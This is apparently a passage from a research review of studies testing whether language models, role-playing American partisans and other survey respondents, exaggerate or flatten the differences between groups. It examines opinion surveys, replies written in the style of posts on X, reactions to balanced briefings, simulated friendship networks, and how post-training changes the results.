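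In every simulation, the parties were too far apart and their members too alike. The gap ratios, from 1.4 to 2.2, are much smaller than the ratios for the variation explained by party, from 2.5 to 7.6, because explained variation depends on squared differences and combines both errors. Suppose party explains 10 percent of the variation among real people, or 10 units of variance out of 100. If a model doubles the gap between the parties, the variance between them grows from 10 units to 40. If it also halves the standard deviation within them, the variance within parties shrinks from 90 units to 22.5. Party then explains 40 of 62.5 units, or 64 percent. Party can therefore seem to matter "six times as much" in a simulation when the gap is only twice as wide as the real one.

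The policy and spending surveys come from studies published in 2018 and 2017, and the parties may have moved apart since then. The surveys' age can't fully explain the exaggeration, because both models tested on the 2024 survey also exaggerated the gap between the parties. But their gap ratios were lower on that survey, so the age of the other two may account for some of the difference.

GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models on every measure, but this doesn't show that stronger models exaggerate more. Bang, Kim and Min tested it on only one survey and had it answer all 14 questions in a single response, while the other two models answered each question separately. A model that can see its earlier answers may give later answers that fit the same character, which would strengthen the correlations between issues.

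Those correlations matter because real people's opinions on different issues are only loosely related. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) used the word "constraint" for how well a person's opinion on one issue, such as taxes, predicts their opinion on another, such as foreign aid. He found that constraint was fairly high among political elites but low in the general public, especially among people who knew little about politics. Most citizens had not learned which opinions were supposed to go together, so they combined them in many different ways.

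Converse also found that on some issues, people's answers changed over two to four years almost as if they were answering at random. He concluded that many had no real opinions on those issues, rather than unusual but coherent ones. Later political scientists have blamed part of this instability on imprecise survey questions. In the policy survey that Bang, Kim and Min used, only 8 percent of answers switched sides of the scale when people answered again ten days later. People can therefore have fairly stable opinions that don't follow a party line. Even when someone's opinions do line up, they may not depend on each other. In survey experiments, Coppock and Green (2022) found that changing one attitude need not change related ones.

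Simulated people have much more consistent opinions across issues than survey respondents do. In the simulations, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in the surveys. Bang, Kim and Min compare the result to a population of ideologues. A model would probably produce this pattern if it learned about Democrats and Republicans mainly from people who write a lot about politics, since politically engaged people have the most consistent opinions. But a model that had no information about the public except each party's platform could produce the same pattern, so the correlations aren't enough to identify the source of the error.

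Making the answers more random doesn't solve the problem. Higher randomness settings, longer life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes all weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person's answers less stable. With these methods, Qwen3.8-27B's simulated people switched sides 15 to 18 percent of the time when asked the same question twice, about double the rate among real people. The simulated people lack lasting disagreement with their own party, which the repair proposed by Bang, Kim and Min tries to add.

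### Climate change and misinformation

In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models mostly narrowed the differences between groups rather than widening them. Six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, answered 20 questions about climate change in the roles of 978 people from a December 2024 survey. The simulated answers had 28 percent less variance than the real ones. The models tended to make groups that worry little about climate change seem more concerned than they are, and groups that worry a lot seem less concerned.

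Even a perfect model would produce a little of this narrowing. A small group's real average is sometimes unusually high or low by chance, and a model can't predict when that will happen.

People who described themselves as very conservative were an exception to the narrowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, and relative to moderates, the models underestimated this group's concern by 0.08, the largest error for any ideological group. They underestimated liberals' concern by 0.03 and overestimated ordinary conservatives' by 0.01, an error too small to distinguish from zero. The models therefore narrowed the gap between liberals and ordinary conservatives by about 0.04 but widened the gap between liberals and the very conservative by about 0.05.

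The six models also differed from each other. Meta's Llama 3 overestimated conservatives' concern by 0.08, while GPT-5 underestimated it by 0.03. Asked whether global warming is happening, Llama 3 gave the same answer for all 977 profiles, so its simulated liberals and conservatives agreed completely. When a model has a strong default answer, its simulated groups can agree where real groups disagree, whatever the persona prompt contains.

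The models also applied the same gender difference across racial and ethnic groups. In the survey, White and Hispanic women were more concerned about climate change than men of the same group, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The simulated women were more concerned than the simulated men in all three groups. Comparing men and women overall would not reveal this error.

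Models exaggerated most of the differences in how people respond to misinformation. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used two surveys from the United States and one from South Korea. Participants had rated the accuracy of false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said whether they would share them. The models received each participant's demographics, attitudes and media habits, and information about the people the participant talks to.

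These profiles explained 4 to 23 percent of the variation in real people's answers, but 58 to 87 percent of the variation in simulated ones. The models relied too much on political leaning and on attitudes such as trust in science. They gave little weight to people's social networks, which helped predict the real answers. As a result, they widened the differences between people who trust science and people who don't, but narrowed those between people with different social circles.

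The simulated people were also too consistent in what they believed and what they shared. The correlation between believing a claim and sharing it was 0.74 to 0.96 in the simulations, compared with 0.34 to 0.61 in the surveys. Real people may share a claim they don't believe as a joke or to show loyalty.

Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models before making these comparisons. Averaging cancels out much of the randomness in each model's answers, so the contrast with people would probably be smaller for any single model.

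### How models can flatten groups and exaggerate them

Some researchers complain that models flatten groups, and others that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Both can be right, because "flattening" often means that models portray the members of a group as too alike, and they can do this while also portraying the groups as too far apart.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured both in the same simulation. They built 14,000 persona prompts from participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions. The table splits the variance of the answers into the part explained by the persona and the rest, with the total for real people set to 1. The last two columns are derived from the published shares.

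| | Explained by the persona | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The models' answers vary too little in total, but they differ too much between people with different profiles. The persona explains 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance as it should, so the differences between profiles are 1.6 to 1.8 times too large in standard deviations. Most of the variation among people with the same profile is missing, and repeated answers to the same prompt added only about 12 percent of the variation found among real people with the same profile.

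In effect, the models give the typical answer for a profile. Their answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average for people with that profile, while real people's own answers correlated with it at 0.44. The models' answers correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with those of the particular person behind the profile. Suchecki and Florès also found that the models tend to rely on whichever part of the profile is closest in meaning to the question, which may be why political labels affect answers to political questions so strongly.

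The two errors don't always occur together. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill out a workplace questionnaire as Lithuanian employees, then changed one detail of each profile. Changing whether the person was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between managers and others. Changing education level moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. The models still used too little of the answer scale. The standard deviation of one person's answers across the questionnaire was 0.79 for simulated employees and 1.19 for real ones. The survey had only 263 participants, so its group differences are imprecise, but the results show no sign of the large exaggeration found on political questions.

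In these tests, models therefore understate the variety among similar people more consistently than they exaggerate the gaps between groups. They often exaggerate the gaps when the questions are political and the persona prompt includes party or ideology, but a model's default answers can shrink the gaps instead.

### Playing a caricature while knowing better

A caricature in a simulation doesn't prove that the model has false beliefs about the group. Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict how one specific person would answer. The best prediction for an individual is the most common answer among similar people, even if only 55 percent of them give it. The lookup table follows this rule. It contains accurate data and predicted individuals at least as well as the models, but a simulated public built from its answers would also be a caricature, because everyone with the same profile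 would agree.

That can't fully explain Chen and colleagues' results, since the models also exaggerated when they gave probabilities for every option. A model with accurate beliefs could have used those probabilities to express the real variety. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median excess was about 10 percentage points on both surveys, similar to its results with single answers.

Some models have trouble varying their answers on any subject. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of attempts. They then had it answer 100 Pew questions as 100 different people. When they repeated some of these prompts 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of the combinations of person and question.

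Jang and colleagues added up GPT-4o's simulated answers and got a distribution that was off by 46 percent, on the measure Meister and colleagues used. The error was 22 percent when GPT-4o was asked to estimate the distribution directly. Estimation was more accurate even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's estimates were worst, so missing knowledge can't be the only cause of the simulation's errors.

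A simulated party difference can even run in the wrong direction. On 50 of the questions, the gap between GPT-4o's simulated Democrats and Republicans matched the direction of the real gap only 64 percent of the time. Varying the wording and the order of the options from one simulated person to the next raised this to 76 percent. Some simulated divisions may therefore come from how the researchers wrote the prompt rather than from stereotypes about the parties.

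Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate the answers of the whole public, so their comparison doesn't show whether it could accurately estimate the gap between the parties. Newer models may be able to. In the test on polls from October and November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's average exaggeration of party differences could not have been much more than 40 percent. GPT-6.1-Sol, a closely related model, more than doubled the party gap when it answered as Democrats and Republicans. But the two tests used different questions, and the survey used in the second was much older. To find out whether a model exaggerates a party gap in role-play that it can estimate accurately, researchers would have to use the same recent questions for both tasks and compare the gaps.

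## Tests of simulated hostility, posts and deliberation

People misjudge their opponents' hostility and willingness to break democratic rules more than they misjudge their opponents' policy views. If models learn about partisans mainly from political posts, simulated partisans should be angrier than real ones. Researchers have tested this by having personas rate the other party, reply to posts on X, react to balanced information and choose friends.

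### Ratings of the other party

Kang and colleagues gave personas three surveys that people had already answered. In the first, from Pew in 2022, Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on five traits, such as morality and honesty, with five answer options for each. The other two were Braley's survey on subverting democracy and Moore-Berg's on meta-perceptions.

They tested five base models: Mistral-Small, Mixtral, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Some persona prompts listed a few facts, such as age, income and party, and others were the long interview transcripts. They also tested GPT-4o agents. For these, a model in the role of an expert, such as a psychologist, first writes notes on the person's life story, and GPT-4o then uses the notes to reason about how that person would answer.

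The table shows three gaps, each on its own scale. Hostility is Democrats' rating of Democrats minus Republicans' rating of Democrats. Expected subversion is how willing Democrats think Republicans are to subvert democracy, minus how willing Republicans say they are. The last column shows how much Republicans exaggerate Democrats' feelings about the parties. The ranges cover all five base models.

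| | Hostility | Expected subversion | Meta-perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 0.45 | 1.18 |
| Base models, short prompts | 0.05 to 0.69 | 0.14 to 0.36 | −1.51 to 4.50 |
| Base models, long life stories | 0.70 to 1.26 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 1.01 to 2.72 |
| GPT-4o agents | 1.26 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The hostility figure for people measures real dislike, while the other two measure mistakes that simulated partisans should share.

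Every base model understated the first two gaps, whatever the prompt. Mistral-Small had the smallest hostility gap, 0.05, when it received its persona as a list of questions and answers. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans both gave answers all over the scale, as if their party hardly mattered, rather than consistently moderate answers. The standard deviation within the parties, calculated by dividing the gap by Cohen's d, was about 1.0 for these personas and 0.74 for people.

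The GPT-4o agents, by contrast, had a hostility gap about three-quarters as large as the human one, but their Cohen's d was 3.6, compared with 2.2 for people, because the standard deviation of their ratings was only 0.35. If the ratings followed bell curves, the two parties' ratings of Democrats would overlap by 27 percent among people and 7 percent among the agents. The agents rarely chose the strongest options, such as "a lot more immoral," so they lacked both the partisans who despise the other side and those who don't mind it. They therefore seem slightly too friendly based on average ratings alone, but far too polarized based on Cohen's d alone.

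Errors varied most for meta-perceptions, which are beliefs about how the other party feels toward one's own. With short prompts, some models exaggerated the gap between expected and actual feelings almost fourfold. Llama 3.1 reversed the gap, so its personas expected the other party to feel more warmly toward them than it did. The GPT-4o agents did the same when they answered as Democrats.

The format of the prompt could matter more than its content. When Qwen2.5 received the same kinds of facts about each Republican in different formats, the meta-perception gap was 4.5 with questions and answers, 0.7 in the first person ("I am a Republican") and 3.0 in the second person ("You are a Republican"). A model with a stable belief about how Republicans think Democrats see them should not change its answer this much. It may instead mix up who is rating whom, since the task is to simulate a Republican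 guessing a Democrat's rating of a party. A test of one model with one prompt could have supported almost any conclusion about whether models exaggerate meta-perceptions.

Long life stories made most results more realistic. With them, four of the five base models came within 15 percent of the human meta-perception gap for Republicans. The stories worked better when they were longer and when a second model had removed contradictions, such as a person who grew up in two places at once. That filter brought Mistral-Small's answers on meta-perceptions 41 percent closer to real Democrats' answers and 54 percent closer to Republicans'. But even with life stories, the base models showed too little hostility.

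Post-trained models' own rules of conduct can also override the persona. When Kang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 whether a persona would support closing voting stations in areas that favor the other party, it refused and called the idea voter suppression. Another model ignored the persona and chose "never" on the grounds that the practice is unfair. Answers like these would make simulated partisans look more committed to democracy than real ones, regardless of what the model has learned about partisans.

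### Replies in the style of real users

A model has little opportunity to be rude in a multiple-choice survey. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models write replies to posts on X instead. They chose 1,186 people who had posted about the 2024 presidential election and compared each person's real replies with a model's replies to the same posts. They tested six models, a larger and a smaller one each from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek.

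One prompt gave the model only a score for the user's political leaning. The other gave it the user's name, profile text and 30 past tweets. A classifier then labeled each reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

When given only the leaning score, the models were often less partisan than the people they imitated. DeepSeek's larger model took the expected side in about 45 percent of its replies as Republican-leaning users. When given past tweets, it did so in 95 percent. But its share of neutral replies when imitating politically neutral users also fell, from 71 percent to 13 percent.

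The change is also visible across all replies. Of the users' real replies, 48 percent were neutral, while the models' share ranged from 7 to 36 percent when the prompt included past tweets. The models therefore exaggerated even compared with people who had each posted at least 50 times about the election, a group that is probably more partisan than the public. Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's larger model, wrote a slightly larger share of neutral replies with past tweets than without them.

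Including a user's past tweets in the prompt also made the models' replies more toxic. About 5 percent of the users' own replies counted as toxic, meaning rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The models wrote few such replies when given only a user's leaning, but with past tweets, both Google models wrote more of them than the users did. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. For most models, the replies were typically more toxic than the median tweet, and those of Google's smaller model were often as toxic as the most toxic one.

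The models also overused party symbols. A rainbow emoji appeared almost 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often. More context did not always increase the overuse. Among pro-Democratic replies, 4 percent of the real ones contained a hashtag, compared with 83 percent of DeepSeek's when it was given only the user's leaning and 71 percent when it was given past tweets. Some of DeepSeek's overuse therefore comes from a general stereotype of political tweets rather than from anything a particular user wrote.

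The 30 tweets were all political, so the prompt described people who seemed to talk only about politics. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a user's general tweets might have led to different results. The 100-character limit on replies may also have encouraged slogans, but it applied to both prompts, so it can't explain the difference in their results.

Nudo and colleagues report that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but the evidence for this is thin. The models overused hashtags slightly more in pro-Republican replies, but they also wrote more pro-Democratic replies and fewer pro-Republican ones than the users did. The users wrote 782 pro-Democratic replies and 1,234 pro-Republican ones. When given past tweets, the models wrote 1,640 to 2,527 pro-Democratic replies and 774 to 1,130 pro-Republican ones. These counts don't measure how extreme each reply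 was, so the models could still have portrayed Republicans more crudely.

Models don't always add hostility to political writing. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that comments people write with a model's help tend to reinforce partisan views but contain fewer insults. The model's usual politeness may carry over when it is assisting someone, whereas 30 angry tweets give it a different style to copy.

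### Reactions to balanced information

A simulation could be right about partisans' attitudes but wrong about how those attitudes change. Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using data from America in One Room, a 2019 event that brought together 526 registered voters. The voters answered a survey, received balanced briefings on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, and later retook the survey.

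Wali and Tayyab built a persona for each voter from 13 demographic details. They had models answer the questions as these personas, once without the briefings and once with them. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash played all 526 voters, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each played 100.

Only five questions concerned political opponents. Respondents rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements such as "They just don't know enough." Average agreement fell by 0.21 points among the real voters but rose by 0.50 among GPT-5.1's personas. Wali and Tayyab interpret this rise as growing hostility. Agreement fell by 1.36 points for Gemini, 1.04 for Claude and 1.42 for Llama, five to seven times as much as for the real voters. DeepSeek's average hardly changed.

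The "five to seven times" figure is too high because the published average scores one of the five statements backwards. The statement says that opponents have good reasons for their views. Real voters' agreement with it rose by a full point, which the average counts as more hostility. With the scoring of this statement reversed, real voters' hostility fell by 0.62 points and Gemini's by 1.31, about twice as much. The multiples for Claude and Llama would also fall to about two if their personas, like Gemini's, barely changed their answers to this statement. GPT-5.1's hostility still rose, by 0.53 points.

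The table shows the average agreement with the four negative statements.

| | Before the briefings | After the briefings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.6 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, which was the wrong direction, but they started out much less hostile than people and ended up about as hostile. Gemini's personas started out about as hostile as people and ended up too mild. Someone who used GPT-5.1 to decide whether to hold such an event would wrongly conclude that the event makes people dislike each other more, but the model's personas never disliked their opponents more than real voters did.

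With so few questions, one question can have a large effect. About half of GPT-5.1's increase on the negative statements came from "They just don't know enough," on which the real voters' average did not change. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on four of the five questions about opponents, compared with 12 of 47 policy questions, but this difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

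Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on topics such as pasta, gardening and chess, and the average fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. The test supports their conclusion that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility, but it also shows that irrelevant text can change a model's answers by more than people's answers changed. More than half of Gemini's apparent softening may therefore have little to do with balanced arguments. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the briefings lowered Gemini's average by about 0.6 points and raised GPT-5.1's by 1.25.

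The questions may also have confused the models, which had to infer that "those people" meant the other party. GPT-5.1's average rose most for Independents, by 0.69 points, although Independents have no obvious opposing party. When Wali and Tayyab named the party and left out Independents, GPT-5.1's increase shrank to 0.24, and Gemini's decrease shrank from 1.36 to 0.34, not far from the change among people.

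Wali and Tayyab then asked the same questions about the persona's own party. The briefings made GPT-5.1's personas 1.09 points less critical of their own party, while making them more critical of the other. They made Gemini's personas 0.42 points more critical of their own party. Wali and Tayyab call Gemini's result favoritism toward one's own party, but it looks more like the reverse, since most of the statements are negative.

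Besides reading, the real voters also discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts with competing views, which may be what softened them. When Wali and Tayyab added a simulated group discussion, GPT-5.1's increase fell from 0.50 to 0.17, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled. This difference in procedure makes the comparison with people imperfect, but it can't explain why two models responded to the same briefings in opposite ways.

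### Simulated friendships

Affective polarization also affects whom people spend time with. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) made personas from 100 participants in a national survey and had five open models choose which of the other 99 each persona would befriend. The personas included details such as age, religion, education and 2020 vote. The researchers repeated this with different prompts and settings, producing 1,000 networks.

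The survey asked participants how many of their friends and family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Tonin and colleagues used the same scale to describe the party makeup of each persona's simulated friends. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B gave Democratic and Republican personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. The errors were largest for Llama 3.1 70B, at more than a point in each direction.

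The two remaining models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, instead gave almost everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends. Part of this error may come from the method. Only 34 of the 100 personas had voted Republican, so choosing friends at random would give everyone about 34 percent Republican friends, which converts to a 2 on the scale. A real Republican voter may well have reported more. The error may therefore reflect too little weight on party rather than a particular view of Republicans.

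The survey also counted relatives, whom people don't choose, and people's friendships depend on who lives and works nearby. So a model that perfectly predicted whom people would like to befriend could still produce networks more divided than real ones.

A network can look realistic on the usual summary measure of political sorting and still give many people the wrong mix of friends. Tonin and colleagues compared pairs of networks from the same model that had nearly the same overall tendency to connect people who voted alike. In some pairs, the same personas' exposure to a party differed by about a point on average.

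### Why the errors change direction

In these studies, some simulated partisans are too hostile and others too friendly, and the same model can produce both errors when the prompt changes.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, show how much personas' feelings toward the parties depend on the lines in the prompt. They built personas from the 2020 American National Election Study. Like some earlier researchers, they turned participants' ratings of at least 90 out of 100 for a party, politician or other group into statements of love, such as "You love Democrats", and ratings of 10 or less into statements of hate. They then removed political lines from the prompts step by step and compared the personas' feelings toward the parties with the participants' real ratings.

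| Political lines in the persona prompt | Difference between ratings of one's own party and the other party |
|---|---|
| All of them | About 15 points too large |
| Without loves and hates | Close to the survey |
| Also without party, and then without past vote | Too small |

The version that matched the survey on this measure did not match it on others. GPT-4o-mini's personas still attributed almost every good trait to their own party and almost every bad one to the other. That changed only when Michailidis and colleagues removed the party label as well.

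They also put 500 personas on a simulated Twitter, where they could repost, share news and follow each other. With the complete prompts, almost no personas followed a member of the other party. When the prompts left out the party label and what each persona loved and hated, the share of cross-party follows came much closer to what researchers have found on the real Twitter, although no version matched every benchmark. The benchmarks come from state legislators and people who follow politicians, so ordinary users may be less divided than the benchmarks suggest.

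When Michailidis and colleagues added nonpolitical information by telling half of the personas that they love soccer and the other half that they hate it, the political divide stayed the same. As the researchers removed political lines from the prompts, however, the personas began to sort themselves by their opinion of soccer. The researchers suggest that a model treats every line in a persona prompt as an instruction to act on. A real person, by contrast, may rate the other party at 5 in a survey and then not think about it for the rest of the week.

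This helps explain why more context had different effects in different studies. Kang and colleagues' life stories, which cover childhood, work and health as well as politics, raised hostility toward the human level without exceeding it. Nudo and colleagues' 30 political tweets led most models to exaggerate. But prompt content doesn't fully explain the differences. Tonin and colleagues gave every model the same short descriptions, and three of the five still divided the parties too sharply. GPT-5.1 and Gemini also responded to identical briefings in opposite ways.

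These results don't support the idea that models have absorbed one exaggerated picture of partisan hostility from their training text and apply it everywhere. Base models should reflect that text most directly, yet on Pew's questions they made partisans too friendly to each other. Models could still exaggerate hostility when a prompt resembles political arguments online. A page of partisan tweets probably draws on what a model learned from such arguments, while a list of demographic facts followed by a survey question may not. Repeating Nudo and colleagues' test with base models, which haven't been trained to be polite, would be a good way to check this.

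## Comparisons of training data and training stages

If models inherit exaggerated beliefs from their pretraining text, base models should already have them. But most of the exaggeration in tests so far appeared in post-trained models, so those tests can't show whether the text or the post-training caused it. Researchers can find out by comparing the same model before and after post-training, or by training copies of one model on different text.

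### The same models before and after post-training

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models, Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, with their post-trained versions. They used 59 questions about the economy, each with four possible answers, from a September 2019 Pew survey. The six groups were Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

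For the simulations, each model answered every question 100 times per group in its own words. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were instructed to answer as a person with that attribute would. For the estimates, all the models gave percentages for the four answers.

The table gives the distances between the groups as multiples of the real distances, so 1 is accurate. An error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey, averaged over the six groups and the whole public.

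| | Distance between groups, simulated | Error in simulation | Error in estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.69 | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 2.24 | 46% | 21% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.66 | 25% | 28% |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 2.01 | 37% | 29% |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.70 | 27% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 2.06 | 43% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 14% |
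| Assuming all answers are equally common | 0 | 27% | 27% |

In simulation, the base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models also more accurately reproduced which groups are close to each other and which are far apart. Across the 15 pairs of groups, the rank correlation between the simulated and real distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

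The ranking on estimation was nearly the opposite. The post-trained versions of Qwen3 and the larger Olmo 3 were more accurate than their base versions, while the two versions of the smaller Olmo 3 were about equal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model.

The exaggeration appears in the simulations only after post-training, but this doesn't rule out the web text as a source. The distance between simulated groups depends not only on what the model has learned about them, but also on how closely it follows the persona and how much its answers vary.

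### Why a base model might understate differences

A base model may treat the line "I am a Democrat" as a minor detail when the next question is about household finances. Suppose that the model answers as a member of the group a fraction *f* of the time and as an average American otherwise:

simulated answers = *f* × group's answers + (1 − *f*) × the public's answers.

The public's answers are the same for every group, so they cancel out when two groups are compared, leaving *f* times the difference between the groups. If the model's picture of the groups is accurate and *f* is 0.7, the simulated groups are 70 percent as far apart as the real ones, which is what Grief-Albert and colleagues found. But if the model's picture exaggerates every difference by a factor *e*, the simulated difference is *f* × *e* times the real one. An *f* of 0.5 and an *e* of 1.4 also give 0.7, as do 0.35 and 2.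 We can measure only the product from the simulation, so a base model could have a badly exaggerated picture of Democrats and Republicans and still make them look too similar.

Chance also inflates the base models' distances. About 80 percent of their replies were clear enough to sort into one of the survey's answers. With 80 usable replies per group, two groups with identical opinions would typically differ by around 10 percent on a four-answer question. Without this effect, the base models' distances would be below 70 percent. Random mistakes in sorting the replies reduce the distances, because they make any two groups look more alike.

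Some evidence suggests that base models follow short personas weakly. In Kang and colleagues' tests, partisans simulated by base models were too friendly to each other, but adding long life stories to the prompt made them more like real partisans. A fixed belief about partisans can't explain that change, since only the prompt was different.

### Why a post-trained model might overstate them

Post-trained models have the opposite problem, which is that their replies to the same prompt are too similar. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences that any two replies to the same prompt had in common. The share was 14 to 24 percent for the post-trained models and at most 2 percent for the base models, although the researchers had set the post-trained models' randomness high to encourage variety.

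If a model always gives each group's most common answer, two groups whose most common answers differ end up 100 percent apart, even if the model has no false belief about them. Two groups with the same most common answer end up identical. The average over many questions depends on how often the groups' most common answers differ. If they differ on 3 questions in 10 and the real distance averages 15 percent, the ratio is

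30 ÷ 15 = 2.

The results without a persona support this explanation. When the post-trained Qwen3 answered for the whole American public, its error was 45 percent, about the same as its 44 percent for Republicans. For the larger Olmo 3, the error was 43 percent for the public and 42 percent for Republicans. A stereotype of Republicans can't cause the errors for the public, because that prompt mentions no group. These errors occurred even though the prompt asked for answers reflecting the full range of American opinion.

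The persona prompt may have made things worse by asking for "the response" that a person with the attribute would give, which sounds like a request for the typical answer. The base models' interview format contained no such request, so the models being compared differed in both prompt and training.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a Republican, and that this intermediate character makes the output less varied. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training reduces variety in all output, whether or not the model is playing a character.

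Even when a model's answers collapse to one reply per group, that reply may still reflect a stereotype. Suppose most Republicans "somewhat" favor a policy, but the simulated Republicans all "strongly" favor it. Lack of variety explains why the simulated answers are the same, but not why they are too extreme.

### Comparisons that would separate these explanations

Some of the necessary data already exist. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the same models to estimate the answers of the same six groups, but they report only the errors of the estimates, not how far apart the estimates put the groups. Calculating those distances would show whether a base model exaggerates the differences between groups even when it isn't role-playing a member of one. Base models are bad at making estimates, so similar percentages for every group wouldn't prove that they lack information about the groups, but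 exaggerated differences would be hard to attribute to weak role-play.

Post-training reduced the smaller Olmo 3's error in estimating the opinions of the whole public from 24 to 18 percent. But its error for very conservative people rose from 27 to 37 percent, and its error for very liberal people also rose slightly. The larger Olmo 3 shows much less of this pattern. A stereotype of ideological groups could produce it, but so could other mistakes, because the published errors don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

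To test for weak role-play, researchers could make the persona more detailed in steps, from a party label to a full interview, and measure the distance between the groups at each step. If a base model's picture of the groups is accurate, the distance should rise toward the real one and stop there. If it kept rising, that would suggest the model exaggerates the distance and that weak role-play had obscured this. The longer prompts would need to avoid adding political details that are rare among real party members, or they would describe unusually partisan people.

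Researchers need a different benchmark for models whose answers have collapsed. They could replace every real group's survey answers with that group's most common answer and recalculate the distances between groups. If these collapsed survey results are also twice as far apart as the original ones, a post-trained model that doubles the differences has not shown a stereotype. If they are only 1.3 times as far apart, something besides collapse is also widening the model's differences.

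Researchers could also give the same prompt to a model at every stage of its training. The Allen Institute publishes versions of Olmo 3 saved before post-training, after training on example conversations, and after training on preferred answers. If the distance jumps at one of these stages, researchers would know which training data to inspect.

### What instruction training changes on other questions

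A much larger comparison supports the idea that post-training makes answers more accurate but less varied. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and tested 45 models. They call the task simulation, but they asked post-trained models for percentages, which this report calls estimation. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human answers, and 0 means a model did no better than assuming all answers are equally common. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.

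Thirteen of the models came in both a base and a post-trained version. Post-training helped by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divided questions the base models did better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects: post-trained models follow the task better, which adds about 6.5 points on average, but their answers are less varied, which subtracts about 1.7.

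Part of the pattern comes from how the study measures accuracy. Hu and colleagues took the base models' answers from their next-word probabilities, because base models are poor at following instructions, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the method. They also divide each error by the average error of an even guess on the whole dataset. If that average is 30 percent, an even guess scores 67 on a divided question where it is off by 10 percent, and −100 on a consensus question where it is off by 60 percent. The best base model scored only 16 overall, not far above an even guess. A base model with nearly even answers would therefore beat its post-trained version on divided questions even if it knew nothing about them.

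The study by Hu and colleagues provides little direct evidence about false polarization, because its scores don't show whether the models made differences between groups too large or too small. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot and found that five leading models became less accurate when the prompt named a particular group instead of the general population. The loss was 5.0 points for political groups, 9.9 for groups defined by how religious they are and 1.2 for men and women.

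Post-training can also push a model's answers toward the middle. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of models' own political positions, found that after post-training the share of neutral answers rose from 3 to 22 percent in Google's Gemma 3 12B, from 0 to 11 percent in a Llama model and from 5 to 16 percent in Qwen2.5 14B. If a model also gave more neutral answers when speaking as a partisan, its simulated parties would move closer together, so post-training doesn't necessarily widen the gap between them.

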